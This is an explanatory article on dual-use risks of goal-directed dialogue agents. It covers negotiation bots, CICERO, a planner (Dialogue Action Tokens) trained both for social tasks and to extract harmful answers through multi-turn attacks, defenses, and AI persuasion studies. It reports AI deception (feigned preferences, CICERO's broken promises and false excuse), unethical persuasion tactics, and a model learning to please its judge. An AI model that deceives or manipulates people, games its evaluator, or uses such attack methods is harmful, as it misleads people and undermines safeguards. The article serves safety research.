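# Dual-use risks of goal-directed dialogue agents: planning and persuasion turned to harm

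## What goal-directed dialogue agents are and how they can do harm

A goal-directed dialogue agent is an AI system that chooses what to say to reach an outcome over a whole conversation, such as a lower price, a donation or a changed opinion. Most such agents now run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies already use these agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart began renegotiating supplier contracts through an automated platform from the firm Pactum in 2022, because human negotiators could not have dealt with every supplier individually. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) lists customer support, sales promotion and health care among the fields where industry wants agents that persuade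 and negotiate. The agent in *DiPS* (2026) is meant to persuade residents to evacuate in an emergency.

An agent that can persuade a reluctant resident to leave home may also be able to persuade someone to hand over their savings. Methods that can be used to help or to harm people are called dual-use.

Developers usually train an ordinary chatbot to give good individual replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the chatbot to increase that model's score, called the reward. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out that this score mostly applies to one reply at a time, so a chatbot tends to answer at once even when asking a question would serve the user better. Standard datasets of human preferences also mainly contrast conversations in their final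 turn, according to *MUSIC* (2025).

Wu and colleagues changed the reward by having a language model play the user and continue the conversation after each candidate reply. They then scored the resulting conversation for length, engagement and success at the user's task. A model trained this way might ask about the tone of an article before drafting its conclusion. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and time spent was 10.4% lower than with assistants without this training. Planning a conversation ahead is therefore fairly harmless in itself, at least when the reward is based on the user's own goal.

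### A conversation as a decision process

Researchers borrow the mathematics of such planning from games. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, who trained one small planner design for both social tasks and attacks on other models, treat a dialogue as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. The state is the scenario plus everything both parties have written so far. An action is one utterance. The transition is the other party's reply, which joins the history and so produces the next state. The reward measures how well the agent is doing. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of three successive turns, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

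G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A turn here means one message together with the other party's reply, and a planner is the part of an agent that chooses the present utterance for its effect on later turns. Ordinary training from human feedback, in this vocabulary, is a "one-step bandit problem": one choice and one payoff, with no later state to consider.

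The designer has to specify the reward. Zeng et al. (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, reward a persuader when the other party agrees to donate and subtract points when that party changes their mind. In *DiPS*, as in every real conversation, the agent sees only the resident's words and must infer from them the state of mind that will decide the outcome.

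A small price negotiation shows what planning adds. Suppose an agent wants to buy a used bicycle advertised at $200 and has three turns. Its reward for each turn is the number of dollars the seller takes off the price. If the agent opens by asking for a discount, the seller takes off $20, then $5 more, then nothing. If it opens by asking whether the seller needs the bicycle gone by a certain day, it gets no reward for that turn, but it learns that he is moving house on Saturday. The agent can then offer to collect the bicycle tomorrow, which is worth something to him.

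| First message | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total saved | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a discount | $20 | $5 | $0 | $25 | $175 |
| Ask about the date | $0 | $35 | $5 | $40 | $160 |

An agent that looks only at the next reply asks for the discount, while a planner asks about the date, even if it is unsure of the answer. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that the seller has a deadline, and that asking leads to a total saving of $40 if there is one and $20 if there isn't. The expected saving from asking is then 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = $35, which is $10 more than from requesting the discount. The choice also depends on how much weight the planner gives to later savings. With the table's figures, it asks about the date only if γ is above about 0.61.

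The seller in this example also benefits, since he sells his bicycle before he moves. But the agent would get the same reward for saving the $40 with a lie as with a useful question, unless someone writes honesty into the reward or restricts what the agent may say.

### From bargaining bots to CICERO

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), working mostly at Facebook's AI laboratory, built bots that negotiated with a partner over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then had bots practise against an imitator that no longer learned, with the points as reward, and added a planner. Before each message, the planner drafted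 ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score.

Some of the resulting bots pretended to want an item worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" it, though nobody had designed them to do this. People in the training data were mostly honest, so a bot that only imitated them was unlikely to send a deceptive message. But a planner that ranked messages by expected points could still choose one.

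Hard bargaining worked less well against people than against the imitator. The bot with both practice and planning averaged 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2, but only 4.6 to its human partners' 4.2. Only 57% of its negotiations with people ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the plain imitator, because many people chose to get no points rather than give in. The bot outscored its human partners, but it earned no more than the imitator, which averaged 4.7 points against people.

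Meta's CICERO combined a strategic planner with a language model on a much larger scale. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, free to break any promise. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how the planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player will do. The planner then selects moves for CICERO and for the player it is addressing, and the language model writes a message based on those moves. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan, or would hurt CICERO's chances by revealing too much. In 40 online games, CICERO averaged 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

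CICERO judged messages only by how they might affect moves in the current round, and did not model their effect on relationships over many rounds. Its makers tried to keep it honest by basing each message on the move it intended at that moment, and described it as "largely honest and helpful". In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game records and disagreed. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England to defend it. In another case, after a technical failure had taken it offline, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

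In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) later ran 24 games between CICERO and people who knew that a machine was playing. CICERO won 20. It broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans, compared with 1.5% of messages between humans. Its attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for humans. When copies of CICERO played each other, preventing them from talking hardly changed the results. The deceptions that Park and colleagues found are real, but they were rarer than human ones and probably not why CICERO won.

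CICERO needed a special design and a large collection of human games. Current general-purpose models can pursue a goal through conversation with no extra training, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a common set-up for testing any language model on the full game. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues had two general-purpose models send each message as a call to a software tool and receive each reply as the tool's result, with their earlier reasoning kept in view. They compared this with ordinary chat in which the models also reasoned before replying. In price negotiations, the buyer's margin rose from 0.51 in ordinary chat to 0.73 with the tool format for Qwen3.8-Flash, and from 0.38 to 0.51 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The margin is 0 at the midpoint between the two sides' target prices and 1 at the buyer's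 own target. Average donations to charity, out of a possible $2, rose from 68 to 76 cents for Qwen and from 67 to 69 cents for DeepSeek.

In one purchase that the researchers examined closely, the agents more often opened below their target price, then raised their offers and closed the deal. As in the bicycle example, the benefit of the first message came later. But the other party was always a language model, and as the 2017 bots showed, simulated partners can be much easier to push than people.

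### Targets and sources of harm

Such an agent can target a person or another AI model. Attackers who target people usually want to obtain money or information, or to influence a decision or belief. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) includes people who audit AI systems among the possible targets. When the target is a model, the attacker may want it to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse, or to change an answer it has already given. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) measures how often models change their answers, as the share of cases in which one agent drops its own answer for the one another agent is urging.

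People and dialogue agents share only part of their attack surface, which is the set of points where they can be reached and exploited. Vaccaro and colleagues ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents that followed instructions written by 253 people. Much as in human negotiations, friendly agents reached more deals, and dominant agents took more value from the deals they made. But some agents also gained from prompt injection, in which the receiving model wrongly treats text in a message as an instruction, a weakness with no exact equivalent in people.

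The most obvious source of harm is a malicious user who asks for help with a scam and gets it. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 472 persuasion tasks with harmful aims, and most of the models failed to refuse consistently. Those models date from around 2024, so their refusal rates are out of date.

An operator, the business or body that deploys the agent, can do harm without criminal intent. It may reward a sales agent for each sale, whether or not the buyer needed the product. The buyer may mistake the agent for an adviser, whereas Walmart's suppliers know that the other party wants a better price. If the buyer makes this mistake, every improvement in the agent's planning works against them.

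Harm can also come from an agent that deceives without being asked to, as the 2017 bots did. Liu and colleagues looked for this in 100 tasks with ethically neutral goals. Models still used unethical tactics, and adapted them when they had information about the other party's vulnerabilities. They used such tactics more often when told they stood to benefit or when put under pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more of the harmful tasks than any other model, yet used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it accepted, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of how a model will behave once it accepts a task. A language model played the persuaded party throughout, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have given in.

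### Red-teaming and the attack success rate

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. With language models, it has often meant looking for a single message that obtains a forbidden answer. Li and colleagues instead treat red-teaming as a goal-directed dialogue, in which an attacking model converses with the model under attack (the defender) and earns a reward when the defender eventually gives a harmful answer. An attack spread over several messages is called a multi-turn attack. It may reveal failures that single-message tests miss, since *TurnWise* (2026) treats multi-turn ability as distinct from what single-turn tests measure.

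The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had at each request, because an attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The rate also depends on who judges whether an answer is harmful, and on whether the attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know the defence and adjust to it. A defender can reach a rate of zero by refusing everything, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones.

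### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion changes beliefs or conduct by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation does it by deceiving the person or exploiting a weakness. By Park and colleagues' definition, an agent deceives if it regularly leads others to believe false things and this serves some goal other than telling the truth. This definition does not depend on what goes on inside a machine, so an agent can meet it without intending anything, as long as it produces false beliefs regularly and doing so serves whatever it is optimising. Liu and colleagues cover a wider range of conduct, with 15 unethical tactics under four headings: deception, emotional manipulation, coercive control and the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

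These definitions are clear but hard to apply to a transcript. Whether a statement deceives depends on the facts, on what the speaker will do next and on what the listener believed before, and much of this is not in the transcript. Wongkamjan and colleagues had unusually good access to this information, because Diplomacy records every move and they asked players to enter their plans before negotiating and to label their own lies. Even so, when their software flagged a broken commitment, it was right only about half the time. The players did worse, catching five of the 45 lies that humans told one another. They also suspected CICERO's messages of being lies twice as often as messages from humans, although CICERO broke fewer commitments. The researchers also note that some top players deceive others without saying anything untrue.

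Exploiting a weakness is also hard to define, because good persuasion adapts to the listener too. The evacuation agent in *DiPS* is meant to adjust its tone and content to each resident, and a system that plays on people's fears would do the same. In the bicycle sale, the agent learns that the seller must get rid of the bicycle by Saturday. It can use this to offer an early collection, or it can stall until Friday night and name a price he has little choice but to accept. The opening question is identical in both cases, so a safeguard that checks only that message cannot distinguish between the two agents.

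## Dialogue Action Tokens: one planner used to negotiate and to attack

In June 2024, Li and colleagues at Harvard published Dialogue Action Tokens, a method that attaches a small planner to an existing language model. They trained the planner once to help a model do well in simulated social encounters, including negotiations, and once to draw harmful answers out of other models. The models in both experiments are now old, but the work is still a useful case of dual use because the same method served a helpful and a harmful task, and we can see what had to change between them.

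### How the planner steers a frozen model

Li and colleagues kept a trained language model frozen, meaning they did not change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The planner is separate from the model and influences it only by adding to its input.

Before each utterance, the frozen model processes the conversation so far, hₜ. A vector sₜ taken from the model's internal activations serves as a summary of that history. The planner, a small neural network written π with adjustable weights φ, turns the summary into an action made up of 64 numbers:

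aₜ = π_φ(sₜ).

The language model cannot use these 64 numbers directly. Its input consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it converts each token into a long vector called an embedding. A matrix W therefore expands the action into two vectors of the same length as an embedding:

(p₁, p₂) = W aₜ.

These two vectors go in front of the conversation, where two ordinary tokens would stand. They work rather like a short instruction at the top of a page, except that they need not correspond to any words. The frozen model then writes its utterance uₜ in the usual way, by sampling from its predictions given this slightly longer input:

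uₜ ~ p(u | p₁, p₂, hₜ).

The other party replies, the history grows, and the planner computes a new action for the next turn.

Choosing 64 numbers is much easier than choosing words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens, and no planner could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The planner can also adjust numbers gradually, which it can't do with words. If raising one number slightly tends to increase the reward, the planner can raise it a little more.

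The additions are small as well. If a model's embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, W has 64 × 2 × 4,096 = 524,288 entries, while the model itself typically has seven or eight billion weights.

Steering a model this way requires access to its internals, because there is no way to insert the two vectors through a commercial service that accepts only text. This access is needed only for the model that the planner steers. The other party receives ordinary text, so it can be a person, or a model that the attacker can reach only through a company's website.

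### Why freezing protects the language

Reinforcement learning that can change every weight in a language model may push the model towards strings of words that score well but that nobody would write. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's predictions move away from those of the original model. The designer has to make the penalty large enough to keep the language from decaying without greatly limiting what the model learns.

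Because the model is frozen, the reward cannot change the weights that produce the language. The planner changes which of the model's possible messages are likely, but it cannot give the model new knowledge or enable it to make arguments it couldn't make before.

This protection is incomplete because the two vectors need not match any real words, so a strange enough pair could still make the model write nonsense. Training also has to keep the planner's actions within a range where the model writes normally.

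### Training by self-cloning, then by reward

The planner and the matrix start out with random weights, so at first the two vectors are noise. In the first stage of training, called self-cloning, Li and colleagues trained both parts to make the steered model write what the unsteered model would have written. The training minimises

L(φ, W) = −Σₜ log p(uₜ | W π_φ(sₜ), hₜ),

where uₜ is the unsteered model's own utterance. This number is small when the steered model considers those same words likely.

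Self-cloning trains the planner to change nothing, so the second stage starts with a model that writes fluently. From there, a small change in the action should produce a slightly different message that is still fluent. Without self-cloning, the second stage would have to learn from rewards for gibberish.

The second stage uses TD3+BC, a reinforcement-learning method that Fujimoto and Gu published in 2021, to learn from stored conversations. Li and colleagues added random noise to the self-cloned planner's actions to make these conversations more varied.

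TD3+BC trains two more networks, called critics. Given a summary vector and an action, each critic estimates Q, the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, with later rewards discounted by γ. For every stored turn, the method calculates a target:

y = rₜ + γ min(Q₁(sₜ₊₁, a′), Q₂(sₜ₊₁, a′)).

Here rₜ is the reward for the turn, and a′ is the action the planner would take next, plus a little noise. Both critics then adjust their estimates towards y. The method uses the lower of the two estimates because a planner that searches for highly rated actions tends to find the ones a critic has overrated.

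In the bicycle sale, suppose γ is 0.9 and the critics' estimates for the rest of the conversation are $42 and $39 after the opening question about the date. After a request for a discount, which saves $20 immediately, their estimates are $6 and $5. With the lower estimate in each case, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 39 = $35.10 for the question and 20 + 0.9 × 5 = $24.50 for the request. Training therefore teaches the critics to score the question higher, even though its immediate reward is zero.

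The planner in turn adjusts its weights to maximise the average, over the stored turns, of

λQ₁(sₜ, π_φ(sₜ)) − ‖π_φ(sₜ) − aₜ‖².

The first term favours actions that the critic rates highly. The second, behaviour cloning (the "BC" in the method's name), penalises the planner for moving away from aₜ, the action in the stored conversation. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms.

For example, suppose the action a is a single number, the stored action is 0.5, and the critic's estimate rises by 2 for each unit added to a. The planner then maximises 2λa − (a − 0.5)², which is highest at a = 0.5 + λ. With λ at 0.1, the planner chooses 0.6, close to actions whose results are in the training data. With λ at 1, it chooses 1.5, where the critic's estimate may be unreliable. Without the penalty, the action would increase without limit, and the frozen model might eventually receive a pair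 of vectors it could not turn into sensible text.

W appears nowhere in these formulas, so the second stage leaves it as self-cloning set it. Only the small network learns from the reward.

### The social experiment

Li and colleagues tested the helpful use on Sotopia, a simulated social environment where language models play characters with private goals. One character might want to sell an antique chair for $90 while the other wants to buy it for $80. Sotopia comes from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which combined 90 scenarios with pairs drawn from 40 characters to make 450 tasks.

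After each conversation, a judge scores both characters on seven dimensions. Zhou and colleagues had people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, score the same conversations. Where language models played the characters, the two sets of scores correlated as follows, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 none:

| Dimension | Range of scores | Correlation of GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 |
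| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.62 |
| Relationship with the other party | −5 to 5 | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 |
| New knowledge | 0 to 10 | 0.33 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 |

The overall score is the plain average of the seven scores, so it can range from about −4.3 to 5.7. The planner raised the score of one of Meta's small, openly available Llama models from 3.24 to 3.59, slightly above GPT-4's 3.53.

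Li and colleagues concluded that the steered model "surpasses GPT-4's performance", but their evidence for this is weak. The lead is only 0.06, and the 68% intervals around the two scores overlap. Each interval extends one standard error, the usual measure of chance variation in an average, on either side of the score, so the two standard errors must add up to at least 0.06. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is at least 0.06/√2, or about 0.042. The lead is therefore at most about 1.4 standard errors, while researchers usually ask for about 2. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 16% or more of such comparisons.

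The improvement over the unsteered model is nearly six times as large as the lead over GPT-4, so it is less likely to be due to chance. How much the improvement means depends on how reliable the judge is. Li and colleagues used a cheap automatic judge, but the correlations in the table apply only to GPT-4. In a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, other models could not evaluate meaningfully. Even GPT-4 was more likely to score too high than too low when it disagreed with people.

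Training on a judge's scores can make this worse. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model, partly on conversations between GPT-4 agents and partly on its own, keeping those that GPT-4 rated highly for reaching the goal. On Sotopia's hardest tasks, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 out of 10 for reaching its goals and the GPT-4 agent 5.89, while human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. The gap between GPT-4's scores and the human ones grew during training, so the model was apparently learning in part to get high scores from the judge.

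On the full set of tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge, the same small model beat the GPT-4 agent on the overall score, by 3.44 to 3.31. This was a few months before the Harvard planner also scored higher than GPT-4 on Sotopia. Human raters disagreed with the GPT-4 judge in the cases they checked. The Harvard planner also learned from automatic scores, so human raters might not confirm part of its improvement either.

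The conversations were also very short. Zhou and colleagues allowed 20 actions, or roughly ten exchanges, because people could finish most tasks within that limit. Li and colleagues cut this to three rounds. In the negotiation they showcase, the parties never get to dividing the items. A skilled opening may well deserve a good score, but it cannot show that the planner gets better deals. The other party was also simulated, so the experiment does not show how the steered model would perform against people.

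### The attack experiment

For the harmful use, Li and colleagues had the planner steer an attacking model in conversation with a defender. They used 159 harmful requests and gave the attacker three rounds for each. The judge model from HarmBench, a public benchmark for automated red-teaming, provided the reward by assessing whether an answer was harmful.

| Defender | Without the planner | With the planner |
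|---|---|---|
| The model used in training | 5.0% (8 requests) | 28.9% (46 requests) |
| A model not used in training | 3.1% (5 requests) | 18.9% (30 requests) |

These increases are far too large to be chance, even with only 159 requests. The planner also worked against a defender that was not used in its training, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But an older single-turn method succeeded against that second defender on 51 of the 159 requests (32.1%). Planning over several turns greatly improved an initially very weak attacker without making it the most effective attack available at the time.

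Li and colleagues also appear to have trained and tested the planner on the same 159 requests. The results therefore show that the planner carried over to a new model, but not that it would work on new requests. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) later reused the planner for attack and mostly reported gains of about 1 to 7 percentage points over an unsteered attacker, including on harmful goals new to the planner.

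The success rates also depend on the judge. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic judges on attacks of this kind and found only moderate agreement, with different verdicts on a substantial share of answers. It cautions against treating any single judge's success rate as the truth. An attacker trained on a judge's scores may also learn to obtain answers that the judge wrongly counts as harmful, much as Wang's model learned to satisfy GPT-4.

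Both defenders were small models from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of attack success rates in 2026. The experiment provides better evidence about the planner's effect, because the runs with and without it used the same attacking model, requests and number of rounds.

### What had to change

Most of the system stayed the same between the two experiments. The main differences were these:

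| | Social tasks | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal given to the steered model | A character's private aim | An answer to a harmful request |
| Other party | Another simulated character | The model under attack |
| Reward | Score for social performance | Judge's assessment of how harmful the answer is |
| Planner design and training | 64-number action, self-cloning, TD3+BC | The same |

The trained planners differed because each had learned from its own conversations and rewards. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a planner trained on Sotopia would be good at attacking a model. But the method carried over, so someone with a working negotiation system would mainly need a new goal, partner and reward to train an attacker, and a suitable judge for the attack was already public.

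A developer therefore cannot make this kind of planner safe through its architecture. The 64 numbers have no fixed meaning, and the critics work the same way whether a high score stands for a fair agreement or a dangerous answer. A developer can still limit harm by choosing the reward, controlling who can use the steered model, or checking what it writes. The choice of reward protects only against mistakes and bad incentives, because a malicious user with access to the code can write a different reward.

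Bad incentives are a concern even for the helpful version. Sotopia's overall score includes the relationship between the parties and penalties for breaking social rules, which gives a planner some incentive to limit how it pursues its goal. A company that trained a sales agent only on completed sales would remove that incentive without changing the planner's design.

Wang and colleagues selected training conversations only for reaching the goal, so their experiment gives some indication of what a narrower reward can do. They examined one task in which a character's goal was to injure someone, with nine conversations for each model. The original model expressed an intention to injure in all nine. So did two of the three trained versions, which also used more toxic words than the original. The third version, which learned first from GPT-4's conversations and then from its own, expressed that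 intention in 44%, the same share as GPT-4. One task is too little to establish a pattern, but the results suggest that the effect of rewarding only the goal depends partly on which conversations a model learns from.

The judge used in the attack is dual-use, because a model that recognises harmful answers can reward an attacker for obtaining them or a defender for withholding them. Ma and colleagues used HarmBench's judge, which had rewarded the Harvard attacker, to reward a defender. Restricting access to such judges would therefore also take a training tool away from people who build defences.

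### Steering the defender instead

Li and colleagues published the attack as a warning about a "potential new attack surface", and suggested that the same planner could steer the defender. Developers could try this because they have access to the internals of their own models. Before each reply, the planner would use the summary of the conversation to choose two vectors that make a harmful answer less likely in that reply and in later turns. The defender's weights would not change, so the developer could respond to new attacks by replacing the planner, without retraining the model.

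Nobody appears to have published a test of this idea. The only published reuse of the planner seems to be by Horal and colleagues, who also used it for attack. Several later defences share some of its features.

*Guiding Giants* (2025) is the closest in design. It also leaves the language model frozen and trains a small network to steer it. The steering direction is fixed in advance as the difference between the average embeddings of words typical of refusals and words typical of answers. The small network sets the strength of the steering and its weighting within the model. But it learns from examples of harmful and harmless prompts, so its training doesn't reward giving up anything in the present reply for the sake of a later turn.

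*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* tracks the state of a whole conversation, but its "safety steering" detects and filters harmful queries. The defender in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) does anticipate later turns, but it reasons through a tree of possible moves instead of using a learned steering vector.

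Ma and colleagues came closest to testing a defender trained with reinforcement learning on multi-turn attacks. They changed the weights of the model itself instead of using a planner. At each turn, their defender writes a short assessment of what the user wants, commits to a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then writes its reply. In one version, the reward comes from HarmBench's judge. In another, it comes from a simple rule that checks whether the decision fits the conversation, which is already known to be harmful or benign.

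With the judge as reward, the average share of safe responses from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.9% to 92.9% across five sets of attacks. On attacks written by people, which were the hardest, it rose from 38.0% to 71.1%. With the rule as reward, the average was almost as high, at 90.4%. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the rule did better than the judge, with 93.4% against 87.6%.

The improvement came with more refusals of legitimate requests. The judge-trained Llama model's refusal rate on such requests rose from 10.0% to 21.6% in one test and from 30.0% to 50.0% in another, even though half of the training conversations were benign to limit this. A steered defender's reward would also need to discourage over-refusal.

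This defender takes the whole conversation into account but does not learn to plan. Ma and colleagues trained only its final response and treated the earlier turns as given, which makes the task a single choice with a single reward. When they spread the reward over all the turns instead, the model became less safe. Their explanation is that the early turns of an attack usually look innocent, so most of the training signal then comes from turns that are easy to handle. A planner for the defender would also face this difficulty, because its critics would have to identify which harmless-looking replies had helped the attacker several messages later.

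Ma and colleagues also replayed scripted attacks that did not respond to the defender's changes, and they acknowledge that adaptive attackers remain untested. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to worry about this. A defender trained alone against fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless in training but did poorly on other kinds of attacks. Training the attacker and defender together produced a more robust model. The Harvard planner learned to attack a single defender with fixed weights. A steered defender trained the same way, against one unchanging attacker, would probably look much safer in training than it was.

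## AI against expert human persuaders

Simulated partners are a poor guide to how well an agent can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides better evidence. Researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI) and other institutions released it in June 2026. In four experiments, people or AI models tried to persuade 6,923 paid participants across 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, putting their design and planned analysis on record before collecting data.

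The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for two to ten turns, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so an effect of 5 points means average agreement was 5 points higher after persuasion than in the control group.

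The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told them to persuade with facts and evidence, but gave them no extra training or separate planner.

### The human opponents

The researchers selected the human persuaders for skill. They held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A third experiment added 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations each.

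| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over random laypeople. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

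After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and look up what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They also saw how far each of those conversations had moved the other person. Their messages became 19% longer and contained more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, a difference small enough to be chance. AI's lead over them went from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The lead before coaching is 6.0 here rather than 4.6 because this analysis estimated AI's effect separately for each experiment.)

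Some conditions favoured the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from using AI-written text, but this also stopped them from pasting in arguments they had prepared. The human persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Every persuader was a stranger to the participant, and AI may have less of an advantage over a friend or a family doctor.

### Donations and lasting effects

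Participants can change a number on a scale without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment the researchers measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

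Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that donations of a fraction of a pound may reveal little about real giving. The criticism is fair, because someone who gives away 50 pence of a bonus may not be close to setting up a monthly payment. The canvassers also had to type their messages, so they couldn't use their voice or presence. Still, the experiment shows that AI's advantage can extend from stated opinions to a choice that costs a little money.

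In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months after their single conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

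### Slowing the AI down

The AI models wrote far more than people did and replied almost instantly. To test whether this explained their lead, the researchers added a condition to the second experiment that limited the models to messages about as long as the debaters' and delayed each reply by about a minute and a half.

| | Words per message | Delay before reply | Turns | Claims per conversation | Lead over coached debaters |
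|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 6.5 | 37 | 4.1 points |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | 12 | 0.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | About 5 | n/a |

The constrained AI had no measurable lead over the debaters. The margin of error runs from 1.7 points behind them to 1.6 ahead, so it may have been slightly better or worse, but it had clearly lost most of its advantage. Multiplying message length by the number of turns gives about 1,900 words per conversation for the unconstrained AI, 350 for the constrained one and 280 for the debaters.

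The researchers think persuasiveness depended on the number of claims a reader could check, such as a statistic or a statement about what a law does. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of this number accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Constraining the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

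But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, because the constrained AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or the AI argued less well when it had to be brief. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The result may not carry over to speech. A debater who types 54 words in 95 seconds writes about 34 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 150 in ordinary conversation. A spoken debate would remove much of this handicap for people, but an AI could also speak, and nobody in these experiments tested that.

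### Training with a reward for persuasion

Some of the same researchers had already studied what makes an AI persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and again compared opinions with those of a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

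The researchers tried two ways of training a model to persuade. In the first, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The second used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole would be. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model rated highest.

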